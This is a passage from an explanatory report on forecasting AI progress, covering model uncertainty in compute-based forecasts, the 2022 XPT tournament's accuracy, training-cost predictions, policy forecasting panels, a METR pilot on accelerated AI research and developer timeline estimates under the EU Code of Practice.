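The model's target has also changed. It is now an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model now uses METR's time horizons to help estimate the effective compute such a system requires, which makes it more like Cotra's. The new dates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, when the target was a superhuman coder.

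### Uncertainty about the model itself

The AI 2027 simulation shows how an interval can leave out the most important uncertainty. The team gave the doubling time an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. If this is the only uncertain input and the target is 10 years, the results are:

| Assumed curve | Median | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster curve | 39 months | 21–74 months |
| Exponential curve | 77 months | 41–147 months |
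| Either, with equal probability | 55 months | 25–120 months |

The first two intervals cover uncertainty about an input, the doubling time, but not about the model's form, the shape of the curve. The third row allows for only two shapes. If growth in time horizons levelled off, all three intervals could be too early. The team did better to spread its probability over two curves than to choose one, but this couldn't show how many other curves would have fitted the data.

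A forecasting model's form can determine whether a discovery moves its forecast earlier or later. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that language models perform better for the same compute if they are smaller and train on more data. Cotra's model sets the network's size by comparison with the brain, so needing more data for that size made transformative AI look further away. A commenter on her 2022 update objected that a more efficient way to train models should bring it closer. The discovery would do so in a model that fixes the level of performance instead, as the Direct Approach does.

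In 2021, Cotra thought that the error from outside her model was probably smaller than the uncertainty within it, which was reasonable given that her range for the compute needed spanned 22 orders of magnitude. But the model used single values for the yearly rates of change in prices and algorithms, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it as overconfident for this reason. The interval therefore left out some of the uncertainty about inputs, and the largest known error was in an input that had no range.

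Cotra made her largest revision in 2022, when she moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She did so mainly because she had decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, since the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. Intervals around her original inputs would not have covered this change, because it altered what she was forecasting.

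The superforecasters disagreed with the form of both models. Their inputs imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 in Cotra's model and 53% in the Direct Approach. When the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%, even though the institute's definition of transformative AI required economic growth of only 15% in a year. Epoch AI also warned that the Direct Approach's output wasn't its staff's overall view.

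Open Philanthropy originally asked whether the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is at least 10%. The answer depends as much on the choice of model as on the inputs. The first two figures below assume that the probability rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2050.

| Basis | Probability by 2036 |
| --- | --- |
| Cotra's model, her 2020 inputs | About 19% |
| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | About 8% |
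| Cotra's overall view in 2022 | 35% |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | About 50% |
| Superforecasters' direct answer | Below 4% |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability just below the 10% threshold, but their spending forecast was already too low by 2023. A grant-maker who corrected that forecast would be back above the threshold. One who shared the superforecasters' doubts about the whole approach would stay below it, even with better data on chip prices or training costs.

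## What panels of forecasters and AI developers predict

A panel forecast asks people for a probability directly, instead of calculating it from inputs such as chip prices. It suits questions with little usable data, such as how China will respond to a new export rule. But panels have underestimated AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and experts gave 8.6%. The European Union now asks AI developers for forecasts too. Developers know far more about their own models than outsiders do, but they have reasons not to answer candidly.

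### Asking, pooling and scoring

Forecasts can depend largely on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters put the chance of AI that could fully replace human labour by 2070 at 13%. The questions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. People who follow AI newsletters probably expect more of AI than most people do.

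A question also needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer. One question from 2022 was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This rule will produce an answer, but the answer depends on Bostrom's opinion.

Another question was how much more efficiently developers would train image classifiers than in 2012. The official table, last updated in May 2019, showed a 44-fold improvement. Extrapolating the trend gave about 380-fold by the end of 2024. But some forecasters noticed that nobody was submitting new results to the table, and allowed for the possibility that it would stay at 44-fold. Forecasters who agreed about the technology could therefore give answers that differed by a factor of about nine.

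Organisers usually pool the answers by taking the median, which keeps a few extreme answers from dominating. This works less well for ranges, because the pooled range shows how unsure a typical panellist is but not how much the panel disagrees. Suppose three forecasters expect a training run to cost $20–40 million and two expect $200–400 million. Taking the median of the low ends and the median of the high ends gives a pooled range of $20–40 million, which two of the five consider almost impossible.

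The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, forecasters often give percentiles, and a standard rule penalises each one separately. For a 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 times the distance to the true value if the true value is higher, and 0.05 times the distance if it is lower. For the median, both weights are 0.5. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by giving the percentiles they actually believe.

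### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. The institute's publications differ on the split. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

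Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then worked in teams, where they exchanged arguments in writing and summarised them. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

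| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities suggests that the experts did about 65 times better. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but language models improved faster than expected on all of them at once, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than four. A 2023 article co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper found that machine learning researchers and superforecasters outside the tournament were similarly surprised.

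The experts' advantage may come from a general tendency to expect rapid change. On climate technology, where progress was slow, they did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

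Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A policymaker with a reliable trend should therefore have a good reason before replacing it with a panel's forecast.

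Participants who answered these questions more accurately were neither more nor less worried about catastrophes by 2100, so their scores can't be used to judge whose forecasts about the distant future to trust.

### What the panel expected to be spent on training

For one XPT question, about 30 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts forecast spending on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Only five or six of the experts specialised in AI, too few to analyse separately.

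The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% interval of $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million. The experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Those who expected low spending argued, for example, that a shortage of text would keep language models small and that companies had trained some large models partly for status.

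The forecasters also didn't know that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the tournament closed, because OpenAI hadn't announced the model or its cost. Epoch AI now estimates that cost at $40 million, which is more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024.

Whether they were badly wrong about 2024 depends on which training runs count. On Epoch's list, the most expensive model released that year is Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million, which is within the superforecasters' interval. However, the question also covered unreleased models. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, so it probably did much of the training in 2024. Epoch's list gives no cost for Grok-3, but at Grok 4's cost per operation it would be about $460 million. The table applies the percentile rule to the superforecasters' answers, in millions of dollars:

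| Largest run of 2024 | Penalty for 5th percentile ($10 million) | Penalty for median ($35 million) | Penalty for 95th percentile ($70 million) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B, $50 million | 2 | 7.5 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3, about $460 million | 22.5 | 212.5 | 370.5 | 605.5 |

The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts look worse, whichever training run counts. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $500 million to train, which is already more than the roughly $300 million that the superforecasters' medians imply for 2050.

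Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a more accurate forecast. Epoch puts the cost of Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model from October 2021, at $4 million, and finds that spending on large models grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, costs would have reached about $66 million by the end of 2024 and passed $300 million in 2026. This comparison relies on hindsight, because Epoch also used later models to measure the growth rate.

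The panel also did poorly on the price of computing. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of the computation a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. This was partly because the question was about retail prices, while large companies pay less. But some forecasters also used outdated figures, so they predicted future prices above those already available. The organisers could have prevented this by giving everyone the current price.

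### Panels for policymakers

The XPT asked about outcomes as far off as 2100, which is too late to help an official choose between policies this year. Foretell, a forecasting platform that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched in 2020, focused on nearer-term questions. It later became INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. CSET's idea was to break a broad issue into indicators that can be measured within months or a few years, have a crowd forecast each one, and use the forecasts to judge which future was becoming more likely.

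An official who wants to know whether China will get many American chips could ask forecasters about the number of licensed buyers, Nvidia's reported sales to China or the number of imports that Beijing approves. The choice of indicator matters because, in mid-2026, even a perfect forecast of the number of H200 licences would have misled the official about deliveries.

Foretell's approach produces many short questions, which makes it easier to see who answers them well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the US intelligence tournaments of 2011–2015 as evidence that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do much better than a baseline. The forecasting site Metaculus now runs a tournament that compares AI systems with its human crowd.

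The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks the same people about AI, on topics ranging from test scores to hiring. It has asked what share of new employees at the top 15 technology companies will have a year or less of experience in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expects the share to stay near its current low level.

The panel seems to have the same weakness as the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panellists disagree widely. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the highest quarter of superforecasters' forecasts have AI scoring at least 60% by 2030, well above the median forecast. An official who plans for fast progress should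 therefore look at the upper quarter of answers as well as the median.

Raising the median by a fixed amount may not make it more accurate. The climate questions show that panels don't always err in the same direction, and panellists who know about past errors may already have adjusted their answers. The institute instead hopes to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. This is worth trying, though the XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs.

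The institute says it has informed decisions at AI companies and government agencies, but it can't publish most of the details. In one public example, XPT participants expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years, and this forecast partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund the development of better tests.

### A pilot on faster AI research

Officials often need to know what would happen if a particular event occurred. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports a pilot study of such questions, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted whether AI progress would triple in speed if AI systems learned to do AI research.

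The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. Progress counts as a threefold acceleration if effective compute grows as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. The last period that could qualify starts at the end of 2026.

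| Threefold acceleration | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduces the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concludes that results on such projects would settle most of the disagreement. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be much less informative to the forecasters, since many of them already expected AI to achieve those scores by 2027. A test helps settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results or would draw different conclusions from them, which is useful to know when deciding which tests to build.

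The experts' answers are odd, though. If they thought AI had an even chance of outperforming researchers, the two figures would imply a 19.5% chance of acceleration even if AI failed to do so, and success at month-long research would barely affect the chance of acceleration. The small change would make sense if the experts were almost certain that AI would outperform researchers. The small sample would also explain it, because a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities do.

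The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving in a year and disasters as severe as COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this, and many expected physical limits or human intervention to prevent the extreme events. Better tests of AI research ability wouldn't resolve that part of the dispute.

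METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts weren't representative of AI researchers (one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science), and on several questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Replacing one or two people could have changed a median considerably.

### Scoring a policy that nobody tried

Nobody can score the Institute for Progress's forecasts of how B30A sales would have affected the American lead, because the sales never happened. Even when a government adopts a policy, the outcome can only be used to check the forecast of what happens under that policy, not the forecast of what would have happened without it. A forecaster might correctly predict that China will acquire 500,000 H100e under a ban, but be completely wrong about how much it would have acquired without one.

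There is a second problem, which better scoring doesn't solve. The conditional forecasts can both be accurate and still give the wrong impression of what the policy causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smugglers will move either 600,000 or 200,000 chips next year, with equal probability. Congress can give the export control agency more money, which would reduce smuggling by 10%. Congress is also more likely to act if there is a lot of smuggling, with a chance of 80% in the high case and 20% in the low case. A perfectly informed forecaster would expect:

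| | Chance that smuggling is high | Expected chips smuggled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If Congress gives more money | 80% | 468,000 |
| If it doesn't | 20% | 280,000 |

The money reduces smuggling in both cases, but the forecast with the money is 188,000 chips higher than the forecast without it, because the decision is evidence of how much smuggling there is. The difference between the forecasts therefore doesn't measure the money's effect. The METR pilot has the same limitation. A world in which AI outperforms researchers probably also has more investment and better chips, so the rise from 8% to 18% doesn't measure the effect of automated research alone.

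Organisers can reduce the problem by asking directly how many chips would be smuggled with and without the money, given the same amount of smuggling today. This is the right question, but the answer can't be checked because only one of the two cases will happen. An agency that makes many similar decisions, such as which shipments to inspect, can make some of them at random and score the forecasts for those, but a government can't decide at random whether to ban a chip.

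Another approach is to pay forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will answer. This gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that nobody will resolve, and the institute has used it for questions about the distant future. But it also rewards agreement. On AI progress, where most forecasters were wrong in the same direction, someone who expected the Olympiad result would have earned more by hiding that view.

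### Forecasts from the developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Each company that signs defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

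The Code lets companies give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. They have to justify it and explain their assumptions and uncertainties, but they don't have to state a probability. "Between 2027 and 2029" could therefore be a 50% or a 95% interval. A regulator that wanted to score the estimates would need to ask each year for something like the probability of exceeding the tier within 12 months.

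Companies may also use "aggregate forecasts", surveys and other estimates produced with other developers. This option was still under discussion in March 2026. In July, a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code met to discuss the safety chapter and other subjects, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Pooling could hide which company gave which answer, but a median may be the wrong summary. Suppose three developers put their chances of exceeding a dangerous tier within a year at 10%, 30% and 80%. The median is 30%, but a regulator preparing for the first such model needs the chance that at least one company will build one. That chance is 87% if the three are independent and 80% if their progress is as closely linked as possible. With only three companies, the published median would be one company's answer. And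 because each company defines its own tiers, the three might not be forecasting the same thing.

Companies give their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore be unable to check the timelines in them. METR (2025) has published a template for such frameworks that includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. The template makes the frameworks easier to compare but doesn't include any company's forecast.

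Developers have reasons to predict dates later or earlier than they actually expect. A late date makes a company look less dangerous and may delay questions about whether its safeguards are ready. An early date may impress investors and recruits, or support a case for regulation that would also burden competitors. A very wide range is the safest answer because it reveals nothing about the company's plans and will almost never be wrong.

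Scoring would discourage only large distortions. Suppose a company believes it has a 60% chance of exceeding the next tier within a year. If it reports 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. Reporting 50% raises this to 0.25, and reporting 30% raises it to 0.33. As with rounding, the expected penalty grows with the square of the distance between the reported probability and the company's actual belief, so a small distortion adds almost nothing to the score. The regulator would also have few answers to score, perhaps one per company and risk each year, so it couldn't easily tell dishonesty from bad luck.

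Companies can also influence whether their forecasts come true, because they choose when to train the next model, how thoroughly to test it and where the boundaries between tiers lie. A company that had forecast reaching a tier in 2028 could stay below it until then by testing less thoroughly. The AI Office could limit this by asking for the internal plans and test results behind each estimate, and by checking whether the company had started preparing safeguards earlier than its official date would require.
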